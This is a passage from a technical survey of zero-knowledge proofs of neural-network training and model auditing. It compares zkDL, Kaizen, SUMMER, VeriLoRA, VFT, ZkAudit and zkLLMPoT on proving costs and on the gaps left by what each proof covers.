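The test network was fully connected, with about 10 million parameters, and it trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The prover used one A100, a data-centre GPU, with code written specially for it. At a batch size of 64, *zkDL* reports these averages per training step:

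| Steps proved together | Prover time | Commitments | Proof | Verifier time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stacking, even within a step | 49 s | 750 kB | 85 kB | 46 s |
| 1 | 6.2 s | 270 kB | 12 kB | 6.3 s |
| 4 | 1.9 s | 120 kB | 3.4 kB | 1.9 s |
| 16 | 0.84 s | 61 kB | 0.88 kB | 0.84 s |
| 256 | 0.84 s | 15 kB | 0.091 kB | 0.33 s |
| 1,024 | 0.86 s | 8.7 kB | 0.033 kB | 0.19 s |

The reported proving time of less than a second per step is thus an average over blocks of at least 16 steps. Proving a single step on its own takes 6.2 seconds. Stacking saves time because a GPU handles one large batch of similar calculations much faster than many small ones, although the prover's theoretical amount of work stays the same. The improvement stops at 16 steps, when the GPU's memory is full. The commitments continue to shrink per step, because their size under the commitment scheme, Hyrax, grows only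 with the square root of the data. Stacking 1,024 steps should make them 32 times smaller per step, and the measured factor is 31.

The first version of the zkDL paper reported a different model and time. Peng and colleagues give zkDL's time as "tens of seconds" for a network of 10 million parameters, which is consistent with the unstacked baseline's 45 to 49 seconds but not with zkDL's own time.

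*zkDL* compares the prover with this baseline, not with ordinary training. By a rough count, a training step for this network takes about 4 billion arithmetic operations, which an A100 can in theory do in 0.2 milliseconds. At that speed, the proof would take about 4,000 times as long as the training. Small networks rarely use a GPU fully, so the real factor is probably lower.

The verifier's time is a more serious limit. At 0.19 seconds per step, checking a block of 1,024 steps takes more than three minutes, and the commitments for the block total 8.9 MB. Both grow in proportion to the length of the run. Most of the verification is sequential, so it gains little from the GPU.

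The security theorems also cover only a narrow class of networks. They assume that ReLU is the only operation that cannot be written as sums and products, and the worked example, which the experiment follows, uses squared error as its loss. Image classifiers usually end in a softmax, which would need a separate proof. The theorems also assume that the verifier follows the protocol, although it may try to learn the secret data from the messages it receives.

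### Kaizen: one proof for the whole run

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* presents Kaizen, a system designed to keep the proof from growing as training continues. Kaizen proves gradient descent one step at a time and merges each new proof with the proof of all earlier steps. This recursive composition is possible because the verifier's check is itself a program, so the prover can run that program on an earlier proof and then prove that the program accepted it.

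Starting from weights w_t, with a commitment to them and a short proof that they result from the first t steps, the prover proceeds as follows:

1. It trains on the next batch and commits to the new weights, w_(t+1).
2. It makes a GKR-style proof that w_(t+1) follows from w_t and the batch.
3. It proves that a verifier would accept both the new step proof and the short proof it already had.
4. It keeps the result of step 3 as the new short proof and can discard the other two.

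At any point, the prover can hand over the current commitment and short proof. Their sizes do not depend on how many steps came before, and the total number of steps does not have to be fixed in advance. The prover needs the full record of only one step at a time. This type of scheme is called incrementally verifiable computation (IVC).

Expressing the verifier's program as a circuit and proving it takes the most computation, and the prover has to repeat this work after every training step. The sumcheck rounds add little to the circuit, since each consists of a few additions and multiplications. Checking an opened commitment adds far more, because it involves cryptographic operations that are hard to express efficiently in the circuit's arithmetic. Kaizen therefore uses polynomial commitments that the prover can aggregate, combining many openings into one.

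In its simplest form, aggregation combines two claims about committed polynomials into one. Suppose the prover has committed to P(x) = 2 + 3x and Q(x) = 1 + 5x, and claims that P(4) = 14 and Q(4) = 21. The verifier draws a random number, say 10, and both sides form P + 10Q, which is 12 + 53x. If the claims are true, its value at 4 must be 14 + 10 × 21 = 224, which it is. A single opening of the combined polynomial therefore checks both claims. If the prover had claimed 15 for P(4), the combined value would have been 225, and the opening would have revealed the error. The combination is easy with some commitment schemes, such as the Pedersen commitments in zkDL, where anyone can multiply two commitments to get a commitment to the sum. A recursive prover can carry a combined claim from step to step and add to it, instead of proving a complete opening each time.

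Recursion also needs step proofs that the prover can make without interacting with a verifier, so it relies on the Fiat–Shamir transformation, which requires care when applied to GKR proofs.

The benchmark was VGG-11, a convolutional image network with 10 million parameters, trained with a batch size of 16. The prover took 15 minutes per training step. The final proof was 1.63 MB and took 130 milliseconds to verify, regardless of the number of steps or the size of the dataset. A generic recursive proof would have taken 24 times as long, about 6 hours per step, with 27 times the memory overhead.

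These numbers come from a revised version of *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. The first version reported 22 minutes per step and a 43-fold advantage over generic recursion, which implies a baseline of almost 16 hours. The revision recalculates the size of some circuits, and the implied baseline drops by more than half. The 24-fold advantage is therefore less reliable than the figure of 15 minutes per step.

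The revised version also evaluates recursion in the form of a tree. The prover merges the proofs of steps 1 and 2, those of steps 3 and 4, and so on, and then merges the results in pairs. For 1,024 steps, this takes about as many merges as extending a single chain, but in only ten levels. Several machines can share the work on each level once training has produced the weights for every step.

### SUMMER: the same weights at every position

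Recurrent neural networks (RNNs) process a sequence one element at a time, combining each element, such as a character of text, with a hidden state that summarises the sequence so far. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) presents a proof of training for these networks. Even one training step contains a long chain of calculations, because the network applies the same weights at every position.

To compute the gradient, the training program works backward through the sequence and adds up the influence of the weights at each position, a procedure called backpropagation through time. In a toy network with one weight w, an initial state of 1 and no input, the state after two positions is w × w. For w = 2, the states are 2 and 4. The weight affects the last state directly by multiplying the previous state of 2, which contributes 2 to the gradient. It also affects the previous state, and this effect is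 multiplied by w at the second position, which contributes another 2 and brings the gradient to 4.

A proof of this calculation has to show that each position received the hidden state the previous one produced, that w was the same at both, and that the gradient includes both contributions. Without the second check, a dishonest prover could use different weights at the two positions, and every individual multiplication would still be correct. SUMMER uses sumcheck to prove these relations in fixed-point arithmetic.

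RNNs often use tanh, an S-shaped activation function, and a softmax at the end. SUMMER handles both with LogUp, a lookup argument that compares two sums of fractions, and batches many lookups together. A digit in zkDL gives the sign of a number, which is all ReLU needs, but not the value of tanh.

The prover joins the training steps by arranging their commitments and proofs in a Merkle tree, which hashes neighbouring items in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. This top hash fixes everything below it but does not show that the proofs are valid. The system therefore also needs recursive composition, which Li and Fan provide for both the sumcheck proofs and the lookups. The verifier receives one commitment and one proof, whose size does not depend on the length of the run.

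Li and Fan tested the system on a Mini-Char-RNN, a network with 12 million parameters that processes text one character at a time. Proving each training step took 70.1 seconds. The final proof was 165 kB and took 20 milliseconds to check. The conventional form of IVC they used for comparison was 8.5 times slower, or about 10 minutes per step, and used 11.6 times as much memory.

SUMMER's measured proving time per step was about a thirteenth of Kaizen's, but the difference may come from the networks they were tested on. The work in a training step for SUMMER's RNN grows with the batch size and the length of the sequences, and Kaizen's convolutional network has a different structure. Generic recursion took about 6 hours per step for Kaizen's network, about 36 times as long as the 10 minutes or so that conventional IVC took for SUMMER's. If the two baselines are at all similar, SUMMER had much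 less to prove in each step, and that would account for the whole difference in speed. SUMMER's smaller proof and faster verification are firmer advantages, because neither proof size nor verification time depends on the number of steps.

### A second and a quarter of an hour

Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen's 15 minutes as the cost of proving full training steps. Next to zkDL's 0.84 seconds, this looks about 1,070 times slower. Much of the gap disappears on closer inspection:

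| | zkDL | Kaizen | SUMMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Fully connected, 10 million parameters | Convolutional, 10 million parameters | Recurrent, 12 million parameters |
| Prover time per step | 0.86 s in blocks of 1,024, 6.2 s singly | 15 min | 70.1 s |
| One proof covers | A block of steps | The run so far | The run so far |
| Data for the verifier | 8.9 MB per 1,024 steps | 1.63 MB in all | 165 kB in all |
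| Verifier time | 195 s per 1,024 steps | 130 ms in all | 20 ms in all |

Kaizen makes a proof for each step, so it is better compared with zkDL's time for a single step, 6.2 seconds. That reduces the gap to a factor of about 145.

Architecture explains another part of the difference. A convolutional network applies each weight at many places in an image, so it does far more arithmetic per weight than a fully connected one. VGG-11, in its usual form for 32-by-32-pixel images, needs about 150 million multiplications per image in the forward pass, compared with roughly 10 million for zkDL's network. Kaizen's batch was a quarter the size of zkDL's, but if its VGG-11 had this form, each step still contained nearly four times as many multiplications and four to five times as many activations. Batch size itself matters little for zkDL, which needs 6.0 seconds for a single step with a batch of 16.

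Hardware, the choice of proof system and recursion must together account for the remaining factor of perhaps 30 to 40. zkDL's speed depends on a data-centre GPU and custom code, while the summary of Kaizen's results mentions no GPU. Measuring how much each of the three contributes would require running both provers on the same machine.

Recursion makes Kaizen's proofs much faster to verify than zkDL's. For 1,024 steps, zkDL's prover takes about 15 minutes, the time Kaizen needs for one step, but zkDL's verifier takes more than three minutes. Kaizen's verifier takes a fraction of a second, even if the run is a thousand times longer. The better choice depends on how many people want to check the proof and how long the run is. A single auditor with a GPU might accept zkDL's slow verification in return for a far faster prover. A developer who wants thousands of customers to check a model on their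 own computers needs something like Kaizen or SUMMER.

Someone could try to add recursion to zkDL by proving that its verifier accepted each block. But the verifier does a lot of elliptic-curve arithmetic, which takes a large circuit to express, so the result would probably lose zkDL's speed. Kaizen needed new aggregatable commitments to reduce this kind of overhead.

### Where training starts and what it does next

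A proof that every training step was correct establishes little if the prover can choose the initial weights. A company could copy a competitor's weights, start from them and train honestly on its own data for the agreed number of steps. The proof would be valid, but most of what the model can do would come from the competitor. The claim M = L(D, s) excludes this only if the verifier knows that the initial weights were correctly generated from the random numbers s.

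In *zkDL*, the prover and verifier agree beforehand on the architecture, the number of steps, the optimiser and the learning rate, but *zkDL* sets no rule for choosing the initial weights or the order of the batches. *Kaizen* specifies mini-batch gradient descent. Recursion does not solve the problem of where the initial weights came from, because it only carries a guarantee forward from the first commitment. If that commitment contains stolen weights, the final proof will be equally convincing.

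Because Kaizen does not need the number of training steps to be fixed in advance, a prover could also inspect the model after each step and stop when it happens to behave in a certain way, much like the seed-picking that Tan and colleagues measured. A verifier can prevent this by requiring the number of steps to be fixed before training begins, as zkDL does.

The verifier can also easily fix the initial weights by contributing a random seed. A public generator turns the seed into weights, and the prover opens its first commitment to show that it used them. The verifier only has to generate about 10 million numbers once. The same seed can determine which records go into which batch, but the proof must then show that each batch contains the records at those positions in the committed dataset. zkDL's re-indexing check already compares stacks of values according to a public list, so it might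 work here too, although *zkDL* describes it only for values that recur within the network's own calculations. A public order of the positions does not reveal what the records contain.

The optimiser has a larger effect on the resources needed for the proof. The update in plain gradient descent is simple arithmetic apart from the rounding. Adam, the usual optimiser for large language models, keeps two running averages for each weight and divides one by the square root of the other. A proof has to carry these averages from step to step, which triples the number of values per weight, and show that every square root and division is correct. *zkDL* leaves the update to "the selected optimizer", but Adam would fall outside its security theorems as they stand, because ReLU is the only operation they allow that cannot be expressed as sums and products. SUMMER proves the parameter updates of a prescribed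 algorithm, and its lookups could in principle handle square roots too.

### Work since Kaizen

None of the three systems proves the training of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and none was tested on more than 12 million parameters. Allen and colleagues regard better composition across many steps as essential to get beyond toy workloads. Memory is another obstacle. In *Hobbit*, Pappas and Papadopoulos (2025), two of Kaizen's designers, describe provers' memory needs as nearly prohibitive for very large computations and present a general-purpose proof system that uses less memory.

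*Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that could let a developer keep a network's architecture secret from the verifier, which zkDL does not allow. The method breaks the network down into basic matrix operations and proves each one in a standard format. A recursive proof then compresses the whole record and hides how the operations were connected. For M operations on n × n matrices, the prover's work grows with M × n², and the proof's size with the logarithm of M × n. The improvement is in these growth rates, though, which don't show how many seconds a training step would take.

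Other recent systems avoid proving the full training of a neural network. *ZKBoost* proves the training of decision trees, which have no backward pass. Liang and colleagues don't prove the backward pass or the optimiser, so the work of proving doesn't increase with the number of training steps. *zkLoRA* (2025) proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update for language models of up to 13 billion parameters. It can handle models this large because it covers only fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

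## Fine-tuning language models: VeriLoRA and proofs tied to data records

Instead of training a language model from scratch, developers often fine-tune a base model that has already learned from general text. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller set of examples, such as medical questions or customer-service conversations. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common way to do this with less memory. VeriLoRA proves that the arithmetic in LoRA training steps was done correctly. VFT, a protocol in an October 2025 preprint, is also designed to prove that the examples came from a list of records the developer had committed to.

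### What LoRA saves

Full fine-tuning changes every entry of a weight matrix W. LoRA leaves W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses

W′ = W + BA

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so training adjusts 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than full fine-tuning.

The prover has less work to do in the update. After each step, it commits to 65,536 new weights instead of 16.8 million, and an optimiser such as Adam needs running averages only for those 65,536. W never changes, so the prover can use one commitment to it for the whole run.

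The forward and backward passes shrink much less. For every token (a word or part of a word), the forward pass still multiplies by all 16.8 million entries of W, and the adapter, BA, adds another 65,536 multiplications. The backward pass must still carry the error through the frozen matrices to reach the adapters in lower layers. Full training needs three matrix products per layer, and LoRA removes only the one that computes the gradient of W, so the arithmetic falls by at most a third.

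In *VeriLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects proving time. Each step took 122 to 249 seconds to prove, of which the update took no more than 0.2 seconds on any model they tested. The two passes through the model took nearly all of the rest.

### How VeriLoRA proves a transformer step

VeriLoRA is the final version of the system in *zkLoRA*, renamed for the NDSS security conference in February 2026. It trains with plain gradient descent and puts adapters only on the value projection matrix in each layer.

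A transformer layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. In the attention part, three matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives a score. Softmax turns each token's scores into proportions that add up to 1, and the layer averages the values in these proportions. The feed-forward part multiplies the result by each of two matrices, applies a smooth activation function to one product, multiplies the two products entry by entry and then applies a third matrix. This combination is called SwiGLU.

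VeriLoRA uses sumcheck for the matrix products in both passes and in the update, and lookup tables for the activation function. Suppose the prover stores numbers at a scale of 1,000 and the table lists inputs in steps of 0.1. An input of 1.37 becomes 1,370, which the prover splits into 14 × 100 − 30. The prover then shows that −30 is a permitted remainder, that the two parts add up to 1,370, and that the table contains the pair (14, 1,123), since the function's value at 1.4 is 1.123. The exact value at 1.37 is 1.092, but VeriLoRA's tables have 65,536 rows, so their steps can be much finer than 0.1. The function's derivative, which the backward pass needs, has its own table.

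VeriLoRA avoids the division in softmax by subtracting the same number from every score in a row, chosen so that the exponentials add up to 1. For scores of 1 and 2, this number is about 2.31, which leaves exponents of −1.31 and −0.31 and proportions of 0.27 and 0.73. To keep the tables small, the prover splits each exponent into digits:

e^(−1.31) = e^(−1) × e^(−0.3) × e^(−0.01) = 0.368 × 0.741 × 0.990 = 0.27

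Three tables of ten rows each can then replace one table of a thousand. The experiments used five tables of 65,536 rows each, and a single table covering the same range would need 2^80 rows.

The prover supplies the number it subtracts, so the proof must also show that the proportions in each row add up to about 1. If the prover subtracted 3.31 in the example, the proportions would shrink to 0.10 and 0.27, but every lookup would still succeed. Liao and colleagues list checks for the digits, the exponentials and their product, but none for the row's sum.

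The prover first computes G, the gradient of W′, by multiplying the layer's inputs by the error that reaches the values. The gradient of B is then G times the transpose of A, and the gradient of A is the transpose of B times G. G has all 16.8 million entries, so for this one matrix VeriLoRA computes the full product that LoRA could have avoided. Multiplying the error by the transpose of A first would give the same gradient of B with far less work.

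The published formulas for the backward pass are incomplete. The feed-forward part of a layer adds its input to its output, so some of the error should bypass its matrices, but the formula omits this path. No formula describes how the error passes through the attention scores to lower layers. The normalisation layers, which rescale each token's vector, need an inverse square root, and none of VeriLoRA's five sub-protocols covers one. The released code may handle these steps, but a verifier would need to inspect it to know which training algorithm the proof covers.

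### Timings on six models

Liao and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA and OPT families on C4, a public collection of English web text. The prover used one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. Each measured step used a batch of one example. The description of the experiments omits the adapter rank and the example length.

| Model | Commitment time | Commitment size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
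| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 156 s | 136 MB | 1.87 s |
| OPT 6.7B | 285 s | 165 MB | 1.95 s |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 232 s | 183 MB | 2.23 s |
| LLaMA-3.2 11B | 299 s | 228 MB | 2.99 s |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 304 s | 225 MB | 3.49 s |
| OPT 13B | 554 s | 233 MB | 3.73 s |

Proving a step took 122 seconds for the smallest model and 249 seconds for OPT 13B. Making the commitments took longer than proving, so the proving times cannot include it. The two versions of the paper disagree about what the prover commits to, which determines whether it has to repeat this work at every step. The conference version describes commitments to the model's weights, nearly all of which stay frozen, so the prover could make most of the commitments once. *zkLoRA* describes commitments to intermediate computations, which change at every step. In that case, a step on OPT 13B would take 803 seconds for commitments and proving together, compared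 with 249 for proving alone.

An ordinary training step on the 3-billion-parameter model took 0.89 seconds. The proof took 137 times as long, or 312 times with the commitments. Liao and colleagues describe the slowdown as about three orders of magnitude, which is more than their measurements show for this model. The ratio may differ for normal batches, because a GPU trains inefficiently on one example at a time.

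GPU memory use totals 2.6 to 3.9 TB across all layers and phases, but VeriLoRA processes them one after another, so the peak stays below 80 GB. The paper does not report the size of the proofs apart from the commitments.

### Single steps without a proof of the run

VeriLoRA produces a separate set of proofs for each training step and has no recursion to merge them, so the verifier's work grows with the number of steps. For 1,000 steps on OPT 13B, with one example per step, proving would take at least 69 hours and verification about an hour.

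A verifier could link the steps by checking that each one starts from the adapter commitment the previous one ended with, but the published protocol doesn't specify this check. The proofs also don't cover the line of the algorithm that draws each batch from the training dataset, so a developer could train repeatedly on a hundred favourable records, or on records from outside the dataset, and every step would still verify.

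### Tying batches to a list of records

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* addresses this gap. In its protocol, VFT, the developer hashes each training record together with a label that states the record's source, its licence and the version of the code that preprocessed it. A Merkle tree combines these hashes into one. The developer also writes a manifest that specifies the permitted sources and licences, the method of drawing batches, the position and rank of the adapters, the optimiser settings and the permitted rounding errors. Before training, the developer publishes separate hashes of the dataset, the manifest and the initial model. A registry can record these hashes, which prevents the developer from changing the rules afterwards.

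VFT can draw batches publicly or privately. In public mode, a generator turns a shared seed and the step number into a list of positions in the dataset. The verifier recomputes the list, and the prover shows that each record it used sits at the right position. For a dataset of 200,000 records, this takes 18 hashes per record used, one for each level of the tree. The verifier also sees the hash of each record used. VFT doesn't mix a random string into these hashes, so someone who can guess a record and its label exactly can confirm that the developer trained on it.

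In private mode, the positions stay hidden, and the prover shows in zero-knowledge that every record it used belongs to the committed tree. This makes the proof about 6 percent slower. But the random number that determines the batches also stays hidden, and the protocol does not specify who chooses it. If the developer chooses it, they can pick a favourable number, which is the manipulation that Tan and colleagues measured.

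One possible remedy is to run the sampler in a trusted execution environment, which *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* offers as an option. The hardware would then attest that the sampler's code was unmodified, while the proof covers the arithmetic. The preprint reports that this adds 3 to 6 percent to the running time. The attested code would also have to draw the random number itself and prevent restarts, or the developer could still rerun the sampler.

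### Policy checks

The manifest can also limit how often the developer uses certain kinds of data. In one test policy, an epoch (a pass over the data) may include no more than 600 medical records and 900 financial ones. The prover keeps a hidden counter for each category. If a batch of 64 contains two medical records, the medical counter rises by two. At the end of the epoch, the prover shows that no counter exceeds its limit. An auditor can ask for a counter's value without learning which records were counted.

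These checks are only as reliable as the labels. If the developer labels a medical record as general text, the counter for medical records does not increase, and the proof remains valid. The same applies to mislabelled licences. To catch this, an auditor would need to inspect a sample of the records or have the data's supplier sign the labels.

The proof in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also accepts slightly inaccurate results, to allow for rounding and an approximate softmax. Each coordinate of the update has a tolerance, and the softmax approximation alone adds 0.003 to it by default. AdamW, the optimiser used here, usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step, and developers often set this to 0.0001 or 0.0002 for LoRA. Read literally, the rule would let a dishonest prover shift each weight at every step by more than ten times the size of an honest update.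 In the preprint's tests, the proof failed when the learning rate spiked or an optimiser setting changed. Those tests do not show whether it would also fail if many small deviations all pushed the weights in one direction.

### Joining the steps

Each VFT step proof contains digests of the state before and after the step. The second digest is a hash of the first, the change to the adapters, the learning rate and a description of the batch. If a step were left out or two were swapped, the digests in consecutive proofs would no longer match.

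Recursion then merges the step proofs into one proof for each epoch, and then merges those into a single proof for the run. The preprint reports that merging 10,000 step proofs took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs. The final proof is 4.1 MB and takes 181 milliseconds to check.

### Can the two sets of timings be compared?

For examples of 2,048 tokens, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports a proving time of 16.8 seconds per step at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. Both figures look much better than VeriLoRA's:

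| | VeriLoRA | VFT |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Six, with 3 to 13 billion parameters | Not named |
| Optimiser | Plain gradient descent | AdamW |
| Examples per step | 1 | 64 |
| Hardware | One 80 GB GPU | Server with four 80 GB GPUs |
| Proving time per step | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for commitments | 16.8 s at rank 8, 31.2 s at rank 16 |
| Verification time | 1.9–3.7 s per step | 181 ms for the run |
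| Proof of the whole run | No | Yes |
| Batches tied to a dataset | No | Yes |
| Code | Public | No link |

The preprint describes a working implementation with a PyTorch front end and two types of recursive proof system. But it doesn't name the base model, give its size, or identify the software library that makes the proofs. Without these details, nobody can reproduce the timings or tell how much computation each step involved.

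If each proof covers the stated batch of 64 examples, VFT needs about one GPU-second per example. VeriLoRA needs 122 GPU-seconds per example for its smallest model, even without the commitments. To explain this gap, VFT would have to be more than a hundred times faster, use a far smaller model or prove much less of the computation.

The effect of the adapter's rank on proving time suggests that VFT's proof does not cover the whole model. At rank 8, an adapter adds only 0.4 percent to the multiplications for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. If the proof covered the whole model, doubling the rank should barely change the proving time, but in VFT the time nearly doubles. The preprint's estimate of the work also counts the trained parameters and the attention calculation but has no term for the frozen matrices.

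VFT attaches checksums to each layer's activations. A checksum prevents the prover from changing an activation later, but it doesn't show that the frozen model produced that activation. If the proof leaves out the frozen layers, the prover could invent the inputs to its adapters and thereby steer the gradients.

The preprint's figures for the length of a run are also inconsistent. With 200,000 records and batches of 64, an epoch has 3,125 steps, but the preprint reports the time to merge an epoch of 10,000 steps. At 16.8 seconds each, 3,125 steps would take 14.6 hours to prove. Until someone publishes the code and the name of the model, VFT is more useful as a design for binding data to training than as evidence of speed. VeriLoRA's timings are a better guide to how long a step takes to prove, although they depend on what its code covers.

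### The unproved base model

For fine-tuning, the claim to be proved becomes M = L(M₀, D, s), where M₀ is the base model. The commitment to M₀ fixes the starting weights, but the proof doesn't cover how they were produced. LLaMA-2 7B has 32 layers with a width of 4,096, so rank-8 adapters on its value projections would contain about 2.1 million parameters, or 0.03 percent of the model. The proof would cover only how these adapter parameters were computed from the base model and the fine-tuning data.

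As with stolen initial weights, a developer can exploit this if the verifier doesn't recognise the starting point. It could first fine-tune on books it has no right to use, add the resulting BA to W, and commit to the sum as the "base" for the run it proves. VFT prevents this by starting from a public model whose hash anyone can compare. VeriLoRA keeps the base weights private, so the verifier needs separate evidence that the commitment belongs to a particular published model. The model's publisher could provide that evidence by issuing the commitment.

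Even a well-known base model may have been trained on unlicensed data or contain a backdoor, a harmful behaviour triggered by a secret phrase. A manifest that excludes medical records applies only to the fine-tuning, so the base model may still have been trained on millions of medical pages.

Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, propose a narrower guarantee. Their method certifies that a fine-tuned model differs from a trusted base only in permitted ways, with limits on the size, rank or sparsity of the change. For example, limiting the change to each matrix to rank 8 would rule out replacing it with an unrelated matrix. The certificate does not prove which data or training steps produced the change. The verifier must also already trust the base model, and a cryptographic proof of how that model was produced would have to cover its pre-training.

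## Auditing a committed model: ZkAudit, zkLLMPoT and FlashProve

Customers and regulators often want to know what a finished model does, and a developer can prove this without proving how it trained the model. Three systems show how the statement changes. M is again the model, D the dataset, L the learning algorithm and s its random numbers:

| System | Statement | What the verifier sees | What stays hidden |
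|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit | M = L(D, s) and y = F(D, M) | The audit question F and its answer y | D and M |
| zkLLMPoT | v = Loss(M, S) | The test sequences S and the result v | M |
| FlashProve | reply = Run(M, prompt) | The prompt and the reply | M |

The verifier always holds a commitment to M and knows the model's architecture. Only ZkAudit's statement includes the training.

### ZkAudit: prove the training, then answer questions

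In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) designed ZkAudit to answer questions that come up after training, such as whether the training data contains an author's books or whether a platform's recommender hides certain posts. Secure multiparty computation could answer such questions privately, but the team estimates that using a version that withstands cheating participants to train an eight-layer image network might send 5 petabytes of data, for which cloud providers would charge about $450,000.

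In ZkAudit's first stage, the developer proves the training:

1. It commits to each record separately and publishes the commitments in sorted order.
2. It takes random bits from a public source, which determine the order in which training uses the records.
3. It proves gradient descent batch by batch, starting from random weights or a public pretrained model.
4. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

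The public random bits stop the developer from choosing a convenient order, which VeriLoRA's proofs would allow. A developer who dislikes the result could still start again with new commitments and random bits, unless the verifier accepts only the first set.

In the second stage, someone sends the developer an audit function F. The developer runs F on the data and the weights, then publishes the answer with a proof. The proof also recomputes the hash of the weights, so the developer can't answer for a different model. For a copyright audit, F might compare every record with a given book and return the number of matches. If the answer is 0, the book's author learns only that there were no matches. The audit can only find what F checks for, so a search for exact matches would miss a lightly edited copy.

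Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also ran censorship audits and counterfactual audits, which test how a result would change under different circumstances. The developer has to limit the number of questions because zero-knowledge proofs hide everything except the answers. An auditor could reconstruct the data from the answers to enough narrow questions, such as whether the first record contains a particular word.

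ZkAudit's training proof doesn't detect poisoned data, meaning records that someone has altered to make the model misbehave. However, an audit function could check for known signs of poisoning.

### The price of precision

Earlier systems for proving a network's outputs used 8-bit integers and rounded every division down. Training this way loses accuracy because the learning rate makes updates very small. Suppose weights are stored in units of 0.01, the learning rate is 0.01 and the gradient is 0.6. The weight should move by 0.006, but that is only 0.6 units and rounds down to zero, so the weight doesn't move as long as the gradient stays this size.

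ZkAudit rounds to the nearest integer instead. To divide a by c, the prover supplies a quotient b and a remainder r, and the circuit checks that

2a + c = 2c × b + r, with r between 0 and 2c − 1

For 37 divided by 10, this gives 84 = 20 × 4 + 4, so the quotient is 4, whereas rounding down would give 3. In the experiments, the change improved accuracy by up to 11 percent.

A larger scale also helps, but it makes the proof slower. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues measured one training step on a single image with MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier:

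| Scale | Seconds to prove the step | Multiple of the time at 2^12 |
|---|---|---|
| 2^12 | 47.5 | 1 |
| 2^13 | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| 2^14 | 167.0 | 3.5 |
| 2^15 | 328.3 | 6.9 |

Each additional bit of precision nearly doubles the proving time, because the lookup tables for rounding and activation functions grow with the scale. Verification takes about 10 milliseconds at every scale.

The other test model was a small recommender trained on film ratings. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues calculated costs by multiplying computing time by Amazon's rental price for the machines. An audit cost as little as $10 for the recommender and $108 for an image classifier. These low prices evidently apply to small training runs. At 47.5 seconds per image, a single pass over the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, a standard benchmark, would take almost two years on one machine.

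### Commit first, then choose the test

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for proving a hidden model's outputs on a dataset, but not how the model was trained. The method uses zkSNARKs, which are succinct zero-knowledge proofs that need no interaction, and packages them as a certificate of, for example, a benchmark score. A correct score can still mislead, because a developer who has the questions in advance can train the model on them.

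zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues presented in October 2026, addresses this with a fixed order of events:

1. The auditor chooses a loss function and a range of acceptable results.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test sequences and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the model on them, commits to the activations and the result, and proves that the result is correct.
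5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the result lies in the acceptable range.

The default loss measures how well the model predicts each next token. If the model gives the three tokens that actually follow probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the loss is the sum of their negative logarithms, 0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08 = 4.16. Dividing by three and taking the exponential gives a perplexity of 4, the same as if the model had been choosing between four equally likely tokens each time.

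The commitment fixes the weights before the trainer sees the test, but the trainer can still try to guess the questions in advance. If the auditor draws 100 questions at random from a secret pool of 10,000, a trainer who has obtained 100 questions from the pool will on average have prepared for only one in the test. This protection disappears if the auditor uses a public benchmark, because the trainer could have trained on all of it.

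The auditor also needs new questions for every new version of the model, since the trainer knows the old ones after the first audit. The proof is transferable, so customers can check it too, but they can't tell from it whether the auditor chose the test after the commitment. Publishing the commitment with a timestamp would help, but not against an auditor who secretly passes the questions to the trainer beforehand. Liang and colleagues assume that the auditor follows the procedure.

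Adapting the loss function lets the trainer answer other questions. For a fairness audit, the trainer proves the difference between the losses on two groups of people. For a safety audit, the test might consist of dangerous requests followed by refusals, so that a low loss means the model tends to refuse. The trainer can also commit to a reference model and prove that the audited model improves on it.

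### A cost that ignores the length of training

A zkLLMPoT proof covers only a forward pass of the finished model over the test sequences, so the computation it requires depends on the size of the model and the length of the test, not on the number of training steps. At Kaizen's 15 minutes per step, proving a million training steps would take more than 28 years. The trainer can also reuse the commitment to the weights for later audits and only has to commit to new activations.

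Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second for sequences of 512 tokens. These times cover only the operations they benchmarked, which they timed separately, so a complete audit would take longer by an unknown amount.

A sequence of 512 tokens is less than a page of English text, and a serious audit needs many of them so that its result isn't mostly due to chance. If proving also took 131 seconds per 512-token sequence, testing 1,000 sequences on the largest model would take 36 hours without further speedups. A well-funded developer could run such a test for a major release.

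### Equal loss, different data

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that zkLLMPoT does not prove which data the trainer used or how they optimised the weights, although "PoT" stands for proof of training.

The one-weight model y = wx shows why a loss can't replace such a proof. Suppose one developer trains on a single example, x = 3 with a target of 6, and another trains on two examples, both with x = 1, with targets of 1 and 3. The best weight is 2 in both cases. The two models are identical, so they have the same loss on any test the auditor chooses, even though the developers used different data.

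Large models rarely end up with identical weights, but the problem remains. One company might train a medical model on licensed textbooks and another on stolen patient records. If both models reach a loss of 1.9 per token on an auditor's exam questions, both companies can produce equally valid proofs of that loss. A company that copied a competitor's weights could also produce such a proof.

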